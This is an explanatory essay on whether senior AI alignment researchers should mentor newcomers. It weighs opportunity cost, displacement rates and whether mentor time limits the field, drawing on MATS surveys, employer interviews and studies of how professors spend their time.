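# Whether senior alignment researchers should spend their time mentoring

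## What the question is and who faces it

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including when the systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. It ranges from mathematics about when people can justifiably trust a machine to experiments that search a language model for signs of deception. Few people can lead this research and many newcomers want to learn from them, so a senior researcher often has to decide how much of her time to spend mentoring.

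Suppose a senior alignment researcher has one free day each week. She could use it to advance her own project, but two newcomers have each asked her to supervise a project for three months. If she agrees, supervising them will take up more or less the whole day, and her own project will have to wait.

"Senior" here means able to set a research direction and supervise others in it. Age and job title are poor guides to this. Neel Nanda was 26 when 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, interviewed him, and he had worked for about four years on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a neural network. By then he led a team at Google DeepMind and had mentored some 50 people. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is taking applications until 22 November 2026 for a residency in which professors, founders and staff-level engineers from other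 fields each get an Anthropic mentor, so a distinguished physicist may start out in alignment as a junior researcher. Anthropic reasons that AI research increasingly depends on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that such people often do this well already but don't yet know enough about frontier AI to apply it.

### What a mentor does

Much of what mentors have written about their routines comes from MATS, a fellowship programme that began in late 2021 and pairs junior researchers with alignment mentors for about three months. (The initials, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security.)

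Mentors' work begins before the mentee arrives. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS has mentors read and rank applications through October and early November, and many also interview applicants or set tests. Some mentors filter much harder. According to Nanda's *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* (2025), the call for his own stream, applicants spend about 12 hours on a research problem, roughly 32 of them go on to five weeks of online work, and about eight reach the main programme.

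The mentor and mentee then need a project, and the way they choose one varies a good deal. According to MATS, a stream that builds cybersecurity benchmarks assigns the direction and leaves the tactics to the fellow, while the mentor of a stream on the theory of trust in AI discusses his current research and tries to settle on a topic with each fellow by the second week. Anthropic's researchers pitch projects at an opening session, and the fellows have about a week to try some out before they state their preferences.

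After that, mentors and mentees usually meet for an hour a week. One biosecurity mentor in MATS's Autumn 2026 cohort splits this into half an hour on Monday and half an hour on Thursday, and the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley, reports that two or three hours a week is not uncommon. Between meetings, mentees send questions on Slack, and mentors typically promise a reply within a day or two. Mentors give more substantial feedback in comments on shared documents. The biosecurity mentor warns that he will not debug code.

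In Nanda's account, the mentee does the day-to-day coding and execution, and the supervisor contributes research taste, meaning judgement about which problem to choose, when to abandon a dead end and whether an experiment really tests its hypothesis. He argues that this judgement takes a long time to acquire, because feedback is poor, but very little time to use.

A mentor hour here is any hour a mentor spends on mentees, including time spent selecting them, meeting them, messaging them, reading their drafts and writing their references. A contact hour includes only time spent communicating with them. The weekly meeting is therefore only the minimum time a mentor spends, and the total time per mentee has to be calculated separately.

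### Where mentoring happens

MATS is the main example of a cohort programme, in which a group of fellows starts and finishes together. Its main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks, full time, mostly in Berkeley and London. MATS pays fellows in the coming winter cohort $6,400 a month, houses them and gives those on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing, so it mainly needs the mentor's time. Its research managers meet most fellows and mentors weekly, follow the fellows' progress and help when a project stalls.

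MATS has grown quickly. Its summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, with the mentors chosen from 115 applicants. For summer 2026 it announced its largest cohort to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Another cohort began on 28 September 2026 and runs until 4 December. MATS has 631 alumni.

Mentoring a fellow often takes longer than the initial twelve weeks. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months with continued mentorship. MATS (2026) estimates that about 75% continue, and that extensions make up roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. A mentor who agrees to a summer may well end up supervising for a year.

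Other cohort programmes ask less of their mentors. SPAR, a remote, part-time programme, accepts graduate students as mentors and requires no mentoring experience. Kairos, the organisation that runs it, expects most mentors to give between 2 and 15 hours a week. Many mentors in the field are therefore not senior in the sense used here, and the dispute is mainly about those who are.

Laboratories also run their own fellowships. Anthropic's lasts four months, takes several cohorts a year and gives each fellow direct mentorship from the company's researchers. Anthropic reports that over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers, but this figure does not show how much the mentors contributed or gave up.

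Doctoral advising is the oldest and longest arrangement, usually lasting several years. The professor saves time because older members of the group help train younger ones. One laboratory head who mentors in the autumn MATS cohort offers one 30- to 60-minute meeting a week and expects a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student from his group to give feedback about as often.

Finally, in a staff team, supervision comes with the job. The team lead can't turn the mentee away, and the mentee's results belong to their shared employer. People move between these settings. Arthur Conmy was Nanda's mentee at MATS, now leads a team under him at Google DeepMind, and takes MATS fellows.

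### What the free day costs

The opportunity cost of mentoring is the value of the best other use of the same time. For the researcher with the free day, that use is direct research, meaning her own thinking, experiments and writing. Mentoring for one eight-hour day a week over twelve weeks takes 96 hours. If she would otherwise have spent all of them on her project, she gives up 96 hours of direct research. If half would have gone to email and distracted reading, she gives up 48. The displacement rate is the share of each mentoring hour that would otherwise have gone to direct research. People who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions because they assume different displacement rates.

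She should also ask about the next hour of mentoring she would add or remove, rather than the average of all her mentoring hours. Her first mentee may only fill a slack afternoon, but by the fifth she may have to break up her best morning. So she can believe that mentoring is on average an excellent use of senior time and still be right to refuse one more mentee.

The third notion is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the mentoring. If she declines, one of the two newcomers might find an equally good supervisor elsewhere, in which case she would have added very little by accepting. Nanda reports, for example, that in one MATS round five people who failed to reach his main programme found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part in his trial phase. The same test applies to her own project, which a colleague might have done six months later anyway.

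### The two positions, and a ratio between them

The argument for protecting direct research starts from urgency. Marius Hobbhahn raised the question on the Effective Altruism Forum in *What is the right ratio between mentorship and direct work for senior EAs* (2022), some time before he founded the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research. He granted that the community's long-term growth might call for some senior people who mainly mentor, but wrote that some questions need answers now and that the risk from AI will not wait until the community is bigger. On this view, the senior researcher's judgement is scarce, so she should use it on the hardest problems, which are rarely ones a newcomer can finish in twelve weeks. She also can't easily recover the time by delegating work. In a reply to Hobbhahn, Ben Snodin observed that even simple tasks are surprisingly hard to outsource.

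Another reason for a senior researcher to protect her research time is that research may be what makes her worth learning from. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field gives too little status to people who build organisations and training programmes. A critic commented that such organisations need leaders who engage with the core problems themselves, and thought MATS's biggest weakness was a staff without great researchers. Kidd replied that founders should test their ideas thoroughly but need not publish original research to do so. Their exchange was about founders, but it suggests that a mentor who stops doing research will, after some years, be passing on outdated research taste. Neither offered evidence on how fast that happens.

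The multiplier argument, on the other side, is that bringing another person into research yields more than spending the same time doing research oneself. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) gives the simple version. Someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of a career nearly doubles her lifetime impact, compared with spending that time on direct work herself. Bergal says this depends on how good the forgone work would have been and how easily one can win over people of similar talent.

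Nanda's remark about taste makes the argument stronger in the case of mentoring. If judgement takes a long time to acquire but little time to apply, a mentor can guide a mentee's forty-hour week in a one-hour meeting, and over the months the mentee picks up some of that judgement. Mentors benefit too. In a MATS survey after the winter 2023–24 cohort, the most common benefits they reported included gaining mentoring experience, advancing AI safety in general and the satisfaction of helping new researchers.

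Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, on the team that pays for MATS and similar programmes. Most of her case concerns people who would found or join such organisations, and mentoring by working researchers is only one part of what she calls capacity-building. Her essay's most relevant statement for the researcher with the free day is from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the alignment non-profit Redwood Research. He thinks researchers should spend a larger fraction of their time on capacity-building, and that the two kinds of work complement each other. Bergal chose whom to ask, so his agreement is weak evidence that the view is common, but he is a researcher himself and has less reason than a funder to favour training.

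Hobbhahn's title takes a view between these positions, that the answer is a ratio. Amber Dawn, who also replied to him, gave one reason to expect a mixture. She wrote that many people report managing only two to five hours of hard thinking a day, and that they can do work that needs less focus on top of that. If so, a limited amount of mentoring displaces little direct research and a large amount displaces a lot, so the best ratio lies somewhere between none and all.

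Snodin sketched a way to estimate whether mentoring is worth a researcher's time. His formula multiplies the number of days by which she speeds up the mentee by the mentee's likely impact relative to hers, adds the benefit to her own career, and subtracts the time she spends. He suggested adjusting that last term for what the time would otherwise have produced, which amounts to the displacement rate. With invented numbers, if she speeds up each of two mentees by 40 working days, and each is likely to have a quarter of her impact, the gain is worth 20 of her own days, while mentoring takes at most 12. If she speeds each up by only 20 days, the gain drops to 10, and she should perhaps not mentor. Snodin called his formula extremely rough, and the result depends on two quantities that she can only guess. Hobbhahn had asked whether anyone had examined the question in depth. The replies gave him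 rules of thumb and a link to a conference talk, but no measurements.

### One person, one employer, one field

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. One of them is what the researcher with the free day should do. That depends on how well she teaches, how promising her own project is, and how badly an extra meeting would break up her week. Snodin thought that people differ a great deal in how much they enjoy mentoring and that this probably matters a lot.

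A senior researcher's employer has to decide whether to require mentoring, reward it or merely allow it, and what it stands to gain or lose differs from what she does. It keeps the research she does at her desk, while a mentee she trains may go to work for someone else. But mentoring is also a way to recruit. MATS notes that fellows in the Anthropic stream often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. An employer can also make mentoring less work in ways that no researcher could arrange alone. Anthropic's mentors, for example, share one application process, supervise projects jointly and pool their infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told Bergal that he thinks capacity-building is worth his staff's time on the margin and that he encourages them to take part, which stops short of requiring it.

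Nobody has the authority to decide how the whole field should divide its senior researchers' time, although funders influence it through what they pay for. Stefan Schubert, replying to Hobbhahn, tied the question to the older debate about how much effort a movement should put into its own growth. Bergal encourages people to think about their careers individually, but believes that, for the overall allocation of talent, many of the latest hires at research and policy organisations would do more good building capacity.

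An answer for the field doesn't settle what each researcher should do. Suppose the field has ten senior researchers and should give a fifth of their time to mentoring. All ten could mentor one day a week, or two could mentor full time while the other eight never do. The second arrangement may well be better if some are much better teachers than others. If nine already mentor more than their share, the tenth does more for the field by using her free day for her own project, even if she is good at mentoring.

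## Whether mentor time is the scarce resource

The tenth researcher in that example should keep her free day because her colleagues already mentor enough. Whether real senior researchers are in her position depends on whether the field is short of mentors, and people who train and hire researchers often say it is. Kidd, for instance, wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that producing a researcher often takes an apprenticeship with a "scarce group of mentors", who pass on knowledge that is hard to put in writing.

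### What a bottleneck is

An input is a bottleneck when a shortage of it limits output, so that more of anything else helps little. Take a training programme that needs mentors, money and applicants who are ready for research. Its mentors could supervise 100 fellows, it can pay for 80, and 90 applicants are ready, so it takes 80. If M, F and A are the numbers of fellows that the mentors, the funds and the applicants would each allow, the size of the programme is

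min(M, F, A) = min(100, 80, 90) = 80.

Doubling the mentors' hours raises M to 200, but the programme stays at 80 fellows. Funding ten more brings it to 90, and then it runs out of applicants. An input can therefore be rare and expensive without being the bottleneck.

Mentor time is the scarce resource if doubling mentor hours, with nothing else changed, would raise output. The answer is rarely a clear yes or no, because one input can partly replace another. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, for example, the median mentor told MATS that its research managers had freed four productive hours and let them get 10% more done, and valued this help at $3,000. So a programme that is short of mentor time can make up a little of the shortage by paying for research managers.

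The answer also depends on whether output means people trained or people employed. A programme with twice the mentor hours might train twice as many fellows, but if the number of jobs stayed the same, the field would employ no more people.

Nobody seems to have run this test on the whole field. The evidence is what employers say they lack and the counts that programmes keep.

### What employers told MATS

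In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work, and MATS warns that it spoke to fewer people in governance.

Teichman reports that technical organisations have too few senior people who can supervise others. Even when an organisation has money to hire, each senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before quality drops, and growing too fast can overwhelm existing staff. Employers therefore hire only people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda.

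When supervision is the bottleneck, a team lead should compare candidates by what they produce per hour of supervision. Suppose she has eight hours a week to supervise. Some candidates would do excellent work but need four hours each, while others would do good work and need one. She can supervise two excellent researchers or eight good ones. If she can pay all eight, she should hire them unless an excellent researcher is worth more than four good ones.

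Employers' hiring criteria are better evidence of scarce supervision than how selective they are, since any employer with hundreds of applicants can be selective. Teichman's interviewees wanted researchers who could work independently, and he reports that three-month fellowships are often too short to distinguish them from people who do well only under close guidance. The interviewees also relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who had worked with the candidate, because a hiring mistake would do too much damage. An employer with supervision to spare could take a chance on a promising beginner and train her.

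The study has limits, though. MATS describes it as a synthesis of interview impressions and gives no count of how many interviewees named supervision as their main problem. Teichman did all the interviews and the analysis himself. MATS also supplies mentorship, and the report ends with an appeal for donations.

Kidd gave a similar account around the start of 2026 in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said hiring managers tell MATS that they have the money and a clear need, but that candidates fall below their bar. Once a fast-growing organisation reaches a certain size, the main question is whether a new person is good enough to justify the extra management. He mentioned managers at OpenAI with 10 to 20 people each, and one person in Anthropic's alignment science team with 18. Meeting each of 18 people for an hour a week would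 take nearly half the working week. But Kidd also said that this team was tripling in size every year, so a shortage of supervision had evidently not stopped it from hiring, though it may have meant less supervision for each person.

### How the answer differed in 2024

For an earlier report, published in May 2024, MATS staff held 31 anonymous interviews of between half an hour and two hours. They began the interviews because they kept hearing that AI safety's main shortage was research leadership, and early on they found this "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations that wanted more leadership capacity, and even there skill with people often mattered more than research insight. Small organisations usually had a founder with plenty of ideas.

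Employers' hiring needs depended on their size. Organisations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of money and mostly wanted people who could run experiments. Once they reached around 20 staff, they strongly needed people to manage projects and researchers. Safety teams at the large AI companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced experimenters to clear it.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disputed the finding about large companies in a comment. He wrote that managers were the most important role his team was hiring for and that management capacity would probably limit its growth. One of the report's authors replied with a rough estimate that a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees, if a manager makes room for 5 to 10 more researchers and gets credit for half of what they produce. This holds only if the organisation couldn't have taken those researchers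 on otherwise. The author also predicted that, if the shortage became severe, Anthropic would make the management jobs less demanding, as Google DeepMind had done by separating people managers from research leads. If so, part of what employers call a shortage of supervision is a shortage of management, and good managers who aren't senior researchers can relieve it.

By late 2025 Teichman was calling the shortage of supervisors a major bottleneck for technical organisations. The shortage may have worsened since the 2024 report, but MATS also spoke to a different mix of people, and both times it reported impressions rather than counts. A reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 report had held up, and was told that MATS had not expressly assessed this. We can also learn little from interviews with employers about organisations that nobody has founded yet. In 2024 another reader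 compared asking existing organisations how many people with new research agendas they need to asking a company how many CEOs it wants.

The accounts also depend on one another. Kidd edited both MATS reports, and many of the figures that other people repeat come from his posts and interviews. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Zurek (2026) reviewed what she could find on hiring in the field and also concluded that senior researchers who can mentor are scarce, citing research by BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. But she warns that her review leans heavily on Kidd and MATS, and that she had been around the field for only four months.

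### Applicants, places and the size of the field

Mentoring programmes get many applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of its May 2026 review of fellow selection across five cohorts, reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 received offers, or 5.7%. MATS cut the pool to 804 before any mentor saw the applications, partly using scores from a language model. The research streams then tested or interviewed 519 applicants and ranked 189, leaving 63 of those on the waiting list.

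The MATS waiting list is a better guide to what additional mentors would achieve than the ratio of about 17 applicants to each place, which makes mentors look very scarce. Mentors had judged the 63 people on the list good enough to rank, but MATS had no place for them. Admitting them would have increased the number of fellows by half. There were probably more suitable applicants than this, because a mentor with one place has little reason to rank ten people.

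The number of people who want to be mentors is evidence that mentor time is not the scarce resource. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors applied to MATS. They asked for 223 fellows in total, and MATS expected to accept about 80. One reader of MATS's post, who had assumed that busy senior researchers would be hard to recruit, called the number "wild". In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reported that MATS had accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 and 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Over roughly the same period, the acceptance rate for fellows fell from 33% to 4.3%.

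By the test above, mentor hours were not the bottleneck at MATS in winter 2024–25. If the 87 mentor applicants had offered twice the hours, MATS would still have had about 80 places. It may still have been short of good mentors, since applicants vary in how well they can supervise, and some may have asked for more fellows than they expected to get. That would explain how MATS can turn mentors away while employers complain that they can't find any.

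Kidd also wrote in his post that applications from mentors were growing 50% a year and applications from would-be fellows even faster, while the number of researchers in the field was growing only 25% a year. At that rate the field would be about six times its present size after eight years, well short of the 10- to 100-fold growth he had in mind. He concluded that training programmes and founders were the main constraint. He did not explain how he measured these rates, and he described the post as hot takes by someone with a conflict of interest.

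A separate count roughly agrees with his figure for working researchers. Longterm Wiki's *Field Building and Community* reports that Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time staff in AI safety in 2025, around 600 of them technical, with the technical group growing by 21% a year. The figures for applicants are harder to interpret. A critic of Kidd's post argued that the acceptance rate would also fall if a programme's prestige attracted people who care less about the problem. He thought the typical fellow had become a worse contributor to the field. Kidd answered that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved, and the critic replied that these mostly measure skill in machine learning.

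Zurek reports that research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate in 2026, but does not show where the figure comes from. If the technical workforce of 600 that McAleese counts grows by 21%, it will add about 126 people a year, or one for every 16 to 20 fellows. This comparison is crude. Some fellows attend more than one programme or return to a degree, some fill posts that others have left, and McAleese may have missed a good many researchers. MATS also says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went to work in AI safety, though Zurek doubts that other programmes do as well. Even so, unless the count is far too low, most of this year's fellows can't expect a new technical post in the field. If twice as many people offered to mentor, even more fellows would be in that position.

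Zurek also reports, from her own research that was not yet published, that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, although many of them take under 3% of applicants. A shortage of mentors alone can't explain this. Perhaps few applicants are ready, or reviewers with thousands of applications to read overlook many who are. In either case, more mentor hours would only add to the unfilled places, unless the mentors spent them reading applications.

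### Other candidates for the bottleneck

Money is the obvious alternative to mentor time as the scarce resource, but its importance has varied from year to year. Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that in the summer of 2022 "there was capital everywhere" and newcomers flocked to the San Francisco Bay Area, but very few of them got jobs, which were the bottleneck then. MATS's interviewees reported that by 2024 the smallest organisations were short of money. By the end of 2025 the employers Kidd spoke to had money but couldn't find people they wanted to hire.

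Even when money is plentiful, someone has to give it away. Zurek cites Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, who estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety and says they leave promising opportunities unfunded because they lack time. Kidd agreed in his conversation with Haimes that worthwhile projects go unfunded for reasons other than a lack of money. But he said that other funders find it very hard to spot anything good that Coefficient Giving has missed. His programme depends on that funder, so he may view its coverage favourably.

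Some employers face limits other than money or mentors. Teichman found that a few larger organisations clearly had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount rules prevented it. AI companies mostly use their own engineers to turn safety methods into working products, because the work requires experience of very large codebases that researchers can't get elsewhere. His interviewees suggested giving fellows access to large codebases and shared computing clusters. A mentor's explanation of such a codebase can't replace months of working in one.

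Other people point to a shortage of managers and organisers. Kidd told Haimes that field-builders most neglect people who can manage others and also understand the technical work. Zurek reports that research managers are particularly hard to find, and that a good head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. She says advertisements for such generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of them suitable. Her evidence is mostly anecdotal.

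Finally, the field may lack good ideas. Kidd considers this objection and lists research areas that he thinks could absorb many more people, including interpretability and AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. The author who defended MATS's 2024 report recalled interviewees who wanted 50 more experimenters, 10 people to manage them and one or two people with new ideas. But a commenter on Kidd's post argued that keeping newcomers on the right problem is very hard, and that MATS had replaced mentors working on the real alignment problems with others working on easy and useless ones. If he is right, doubling mentor hours would produce more papers but little progress.

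### What one more mentor hour is worth

The value of an extra mentor hour depends on where it is spent. When a programme turns away most of the mentors who apply, a researcher who gets a place usually takes it from someone else, so unless she is an exceptional mentor, she adds almost nothing that the other mentor wouldn't have. In a company team where one person manages 18 others, an extra hour goes to people who are getting very little mentoring. It may also let the team hire someone, unless headcount rules prevent it. A small non-profit that can't afford another salary gains little from an offer to supervise a new employee.

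Each additional mentor is also worth less as more people volunteer. Suppose a team has money for 20 more researchers and each new supervisor can take on 5 to 10. Two to four new supervisors would be enough, and any more would have no one to supervise. If many senior researchers read that mentors are scarce and all volunteer for the same popular programme, they may end the shortage there within a year while it persists elsewhere.

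So the researcher with the free day should ask each programme or team that wants her what it would do if she declined.

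## What an hour of mentoring costs the mentor

If a programme tells the researcher with the free day that the place will stay empty unless she accepts, she has a good reason to accept, but she still needs to know how much of her own work she would give up. That depends on how many hours mentoring takes and what she would otherwise have done with them. MATS has published figures on the hours. There is much less evidence on what those hours replace, and most of it comes from a survey of about 20 mentors.

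### Where the hours go

A mentor's first task is to choose her mentees. In winter 2023–24, 429 people applied to MATS. It could afford programming tests for only 20 to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors read all their applications themselves to decide whom to test. Each mentor accepted between 2.6% and 33% of her applicants. At 2.6%, a mentor reads about 38 applications for each mentee she accepts. If she spends 15 minutes on each, that is more than nine hours of reading per mentee before any interviews. One mentor who knew an applicant personally kept a spreadsheet of scores to avoid favouritism, and complained that it took a lot of time for little benefit. MATS has since taken over much of this work, and according to its *Stream–applicant matching*, summer 2026 was the first cohort for which it reviewed applications centrally.

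The mentor then helps to choose a project. Once the programme starts, she holds meetings, answers messages, reads drafts and takes extra calls when a mentee gets stuck. Halfway through the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS also had mentors rate each mentee's technical skill, breadth of knowledge, research taste and grasp of how the research might reduce the risk from AI. After the programme, she may write references and help finish a paper. If the mentee goes on to an extension, as most fellows do, she continues to advise, though less often.

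Some programmes add duties that have little to do with the mentor's own mentee. According to MIDAS's *What is the role of faculty mentors?*, mentors in a postdoctoral AI fellowship at the University of Michigan spend several hours a year reviewing applications and several more on a curriculum committee, join group working sessions for two to five days (16 to 40 hours), and attend parts of a week-long bootcamp. Mentoring also takes up colleagues' time. MATS expects a typical fellow at the Alignment Research Center to spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their research.

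MATS has measured only the contact hours. In winter 2023–24 it asked mentees how much time their mentor spent communicating with them each week, and the median answer was 2.0 hours and the mean 3.0. The mean is higher because some mentors gave far more time than others. One mentee reported meeting for only 20 to 30 minutes a week in the last weeks and doing the project mostly alone. Another had a mentor who read the mentee's updates every day, sent ideas several times a week and helped write the paper.

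These answers allow a rough estimate of each mentor's hours. The cohort's 63 mentees received a mean of 3.0 hours a week over a ten-week research phase, or 1,890 contact hours in all. MATS gives the number of mentors as 20 in one place and 23 in another, so the average is 82 to 95 hours per mentor. This overstates the time where mentees met their mentor together, since a one-hour meeting with three mentees counts as three contact hours but takes only one hour of the mentor's time. It also leaves out selection, planning and any reading that mentors did alone. Hours varied widely between mentors, since Nanda alone had ten mentees.

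Later figures come from what MATS tells applicants to expect, so they can't replace a survey. As of November 2025, MATS's *Program Overview* estimated about one to two hours a week per mentee, with more frequent contact on Slack. For autumn 2026, MATS promises at least one hour, and individual streams offer between half an hour and three hours. These figures don't suggest that contact time has risen since 2024, and it may have fallen.

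A mentor can give each mentee less time, but the mentee may get less out of it. According to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a survey of former fellows, the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time or less mentoring experience.

### What mentors told MATS they gave up

MATS also asked the mentors of its winter 2023–24 cohort about the opportunity cost of taking on an additional mentee. For 95% of mentors, the time would have "traded off against progress on their own projects", and for 20% it would have traded off against time spent mentoring their other mentees. Mentors could evidently give more than one answer, since the figures add up to more than 100%. The figures are consistent with 19 and 4 out of 20 respondents, and in a sample that small, one changed answer would move a figure by five percentage points.

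The 95% refers to the next mentee rather than to mentoring as a whole. It shows that almost every mentor would have given up some time for one more, but not how much. Losing an hour a week and losing a whole morning would both count as a yes. The mentors also seem to have thought the time worth giving up. MATS was short of money that winter and could not admit as many mentees as it wanted, and most mentors received fewer than the maximum they had asked for.

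MATS also asked mentors how they would have spent the winter if they had not mentored, and it reports the answers in two ways. In the fuller version, 74% of respondents said mentoring had taken time from "the same projects they pursued outside of MATS". The other 26% would have spent some of the time on projects they had no time for during the programme. These figures fit 14 and 5 out of 19 people.

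Elsewhere in the same report, MATS writes that 74% of mentors would have spent the time on their "(highly valuable) research", and gives this as a reason for its high bar for admission. Readers who see only that sentence will probably conclude that the other 26% gave up no research, which the fuller version doesn't support.

Some mentors also said they would have mentored for a different programme. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, was running two that winter, and MATS thinks these mentors may have had them in mind. These mentors would have gained few research hours by turning MATS down.

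The 74% figure is a share of mentors, not of hours, so it isn't the displacement rate. The survey is compatible with an average displacement rate of about 25%, if 14 mentors would each have spent a third of their mentoring time on their own research and the other five none of it. It is also compatible with a rate of 100%, if all 19 would have spent all of that time on their own research.

The people who answered the survey had all agreed to mentor, and researchers who would have had to give up too much presumably never applied. When MATS chooses mentors, it also considers how they would spend their time without its support, which may lead it to prefer people who give up less. So the survey probably understates how much senior researchers who don't mentor would give up by doing it.

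### Where the $690 an hour comes from

In the same report, MATS says the average mentor valued their time at $690 an hour, compared with $160 for the average mentee. MATS worked out the mentors' figure from two questions about its research managers, rather than asking mentors what an hour was worth to them.

The mentors had to imagine receiving a grant instead of their meetings with the research manager, and to say how large it would have to be for them not to mind which they got. Their answers averaged $5,900 and added up to $88,000. They also estimated how many more productive hours the meetings had given them over the ten weeks. The average was 8.9 and the total about 130. MATS then took the mentors who had reported a gain in hours and compared their grants with the hours gained. Dividing the two totals for all the mentors gives almost the same result:

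$88,000 / 130 hours ≈ $680 an hour.

The totals and averages imply that about 15 mentors answered. The $690 figure is based on fewer, since some reported no gain in hours.

The main problem is that the grant a mentor names covers everything they liked about having a research manager, while the hours cover only the time saved. One mentor said the research manager's weekly meetings brought up small problems and dissatisfaction that the mentor would otherwise have caught much later or not at all, which is worth money even if it saves no time. MATS notes that some people reported no extra hours and still named a grant above zero. Presumably the mentors who did gain hours also valued other things, so dividing their whole grant by the hours would overstate the value of an hour. If a mentor names $3,000 and gains four hours, the method gives $750 an hour, but if only $1,000 of the grant was for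 the time, the right answer is $250.

The small sample makes this worse, because a few large answers pull the mean grant up to about twice the median of $3,000. The grants were hypothetical, and mentors may have pictured them as research funding or as money for themselves, which they would value differently. Even an accurate figure would measure only what the hour is worth to the mentor, and the field might value an hour of her research very differently.

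### Whether mentoring fits into spare hours

Many people report that they can do at most two to five hours of hard thinking a day, or 10 to 25 hours over a five-day week. That leaves at least 15 hours of a 40-hour week for other things. If mentoring fits into those hours, the displacement rate is close to zero.

Surveys of American professors support part of this. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) reports that professors expect to spend about 20 hours a week on research, 7 on fundraising and 24 on everything else, including teaching and administration. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), which covers 4,175 professors at about 150 of the largest research institutions, reports a 49.9-hour week, 39% of it spent on research. Their figures for fundraising differ, at 15% of the week in one and 9% in the other, but both put research at about 20 hours. That is four hours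 of a ten-hour day, well within the range people report for hard thinking.

But the professors' other 30 hours are already full. A professor who adds five hours of mentoring has to drop something else or work longer, and *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023) reports that professors already expect to work nearly eight hours a week more than the average full-time worker. The lighter work that mentoring displaces can also be valuable. The professors in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* expect their seven weekly hours of fundraising to bring in about $130,000 a year. That averages roughly $370 an hour over 50 weeks, though the last hour may well bring in less. A researcher who runs a small non-profit could therefore have a displacement rate of zero and still lose a lot by mentoring, if it takes the hours she would have spent raising money for a colleague's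 salary.

An older survey, cited in *To Apply or Not to Apply* (2015), is some evidence against the idea that only stamina limits research. It covered 23,824 full-time academics at 417 American colleges and universities. During teaching semesters, they spent 10.7 hours a week on research and scholarly writing at public universities, 14.5 at private universities, and fewer than six at four-year colleges, where teaching is usually a larger part of the job. Other duties probably use up time and attention that academics at four-year colleges could have given to research, since it is hard to believe they can concentrate for only an hour a day. A heavy load of mentoring might do the same. The comparison is quite confounded, though, because four-year colleges also hire people with different interests and expect less research from them.

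None of these surveys fits alignment researchers very well. Most alignment researchers work at companies and non-profits, where their lighter hours go on hiring, planning and reviewing code rather than on teaching. The professors in the recent papers forecast how they would spend the next five years instead of recording their actual hours. Their choices included "research" and "fundraising" but not supervision, so some may have counted meetings with doctoral students as research. If so, they spend less than 20 hours on concentrated research, and the 20-hour figure already includes some of their mentoring.

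Some mentoring takes much the same concentration as the mentor's own research. She can encourage a mentee or arrange a meeting when she is tired, but the hours she spends judging whether an experiment really tests its hypothesis, or finding the flaw in a draft, come out of the two to five she has for concentrated work.

A mentoring meeting can displace more research time than the meeting itself takes. Suppose a researcher does her best work from nine to one and meets a mentee for an hour at half past ten. If she then needs half an hour to get back into her problem, she loses an hour and a half of research, a displacement rate of 1.5. If they met at four in the afternoon, when she had already done her four hours, she would lose none.

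How often this happens is unclear. One mentor in the winter 2023–24 cohort told MATS that they got less done at its campus than at other offices, probably because they worked in a public area and were interrupted more often. This complaint is at least as much about the workspace as about mentoring. Mentors can also limit interruptions by answering all their messages at the end of an afternoon, since few promise an immediate reply.

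The displacement rate therefore probably varies between mentors and rises with each mentee a mentor adds. One half is a reasonable guess for a moderate load, but nobody seems to have measured it. A mentor could estimate her own rate by logging her hours of concentrated work for a month before the programme and a month during it.

### What the mentor gets back

Mentors also benefit from mentoring, and those benefits should be subtracted from its cost. MATS asked the mentors of its winter 2023–24 cohort what they had hoped to gain and what they did gain, and the answers mostly matched. Slightly more mentors reported helping new researchers and gaining mentoring experience than had expected to. The largest difference was that many fewer mentors said the programme had advanced their own agenda than had expected it to.

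MATS's explanation is that first-time mentors expected more than anyone can achieve in ten weeks. That is plausible, since 16 of the 23 mentors were new to MATS, though a programme will naturally prefer to blame people's expectations. Either way, a researcher who plans to recover her lost hours through her mentees' work will probably recover fewer than she expects. Some mentors do recover them, and MATS still lists progress on the mentor's own projects among the most common benefits.

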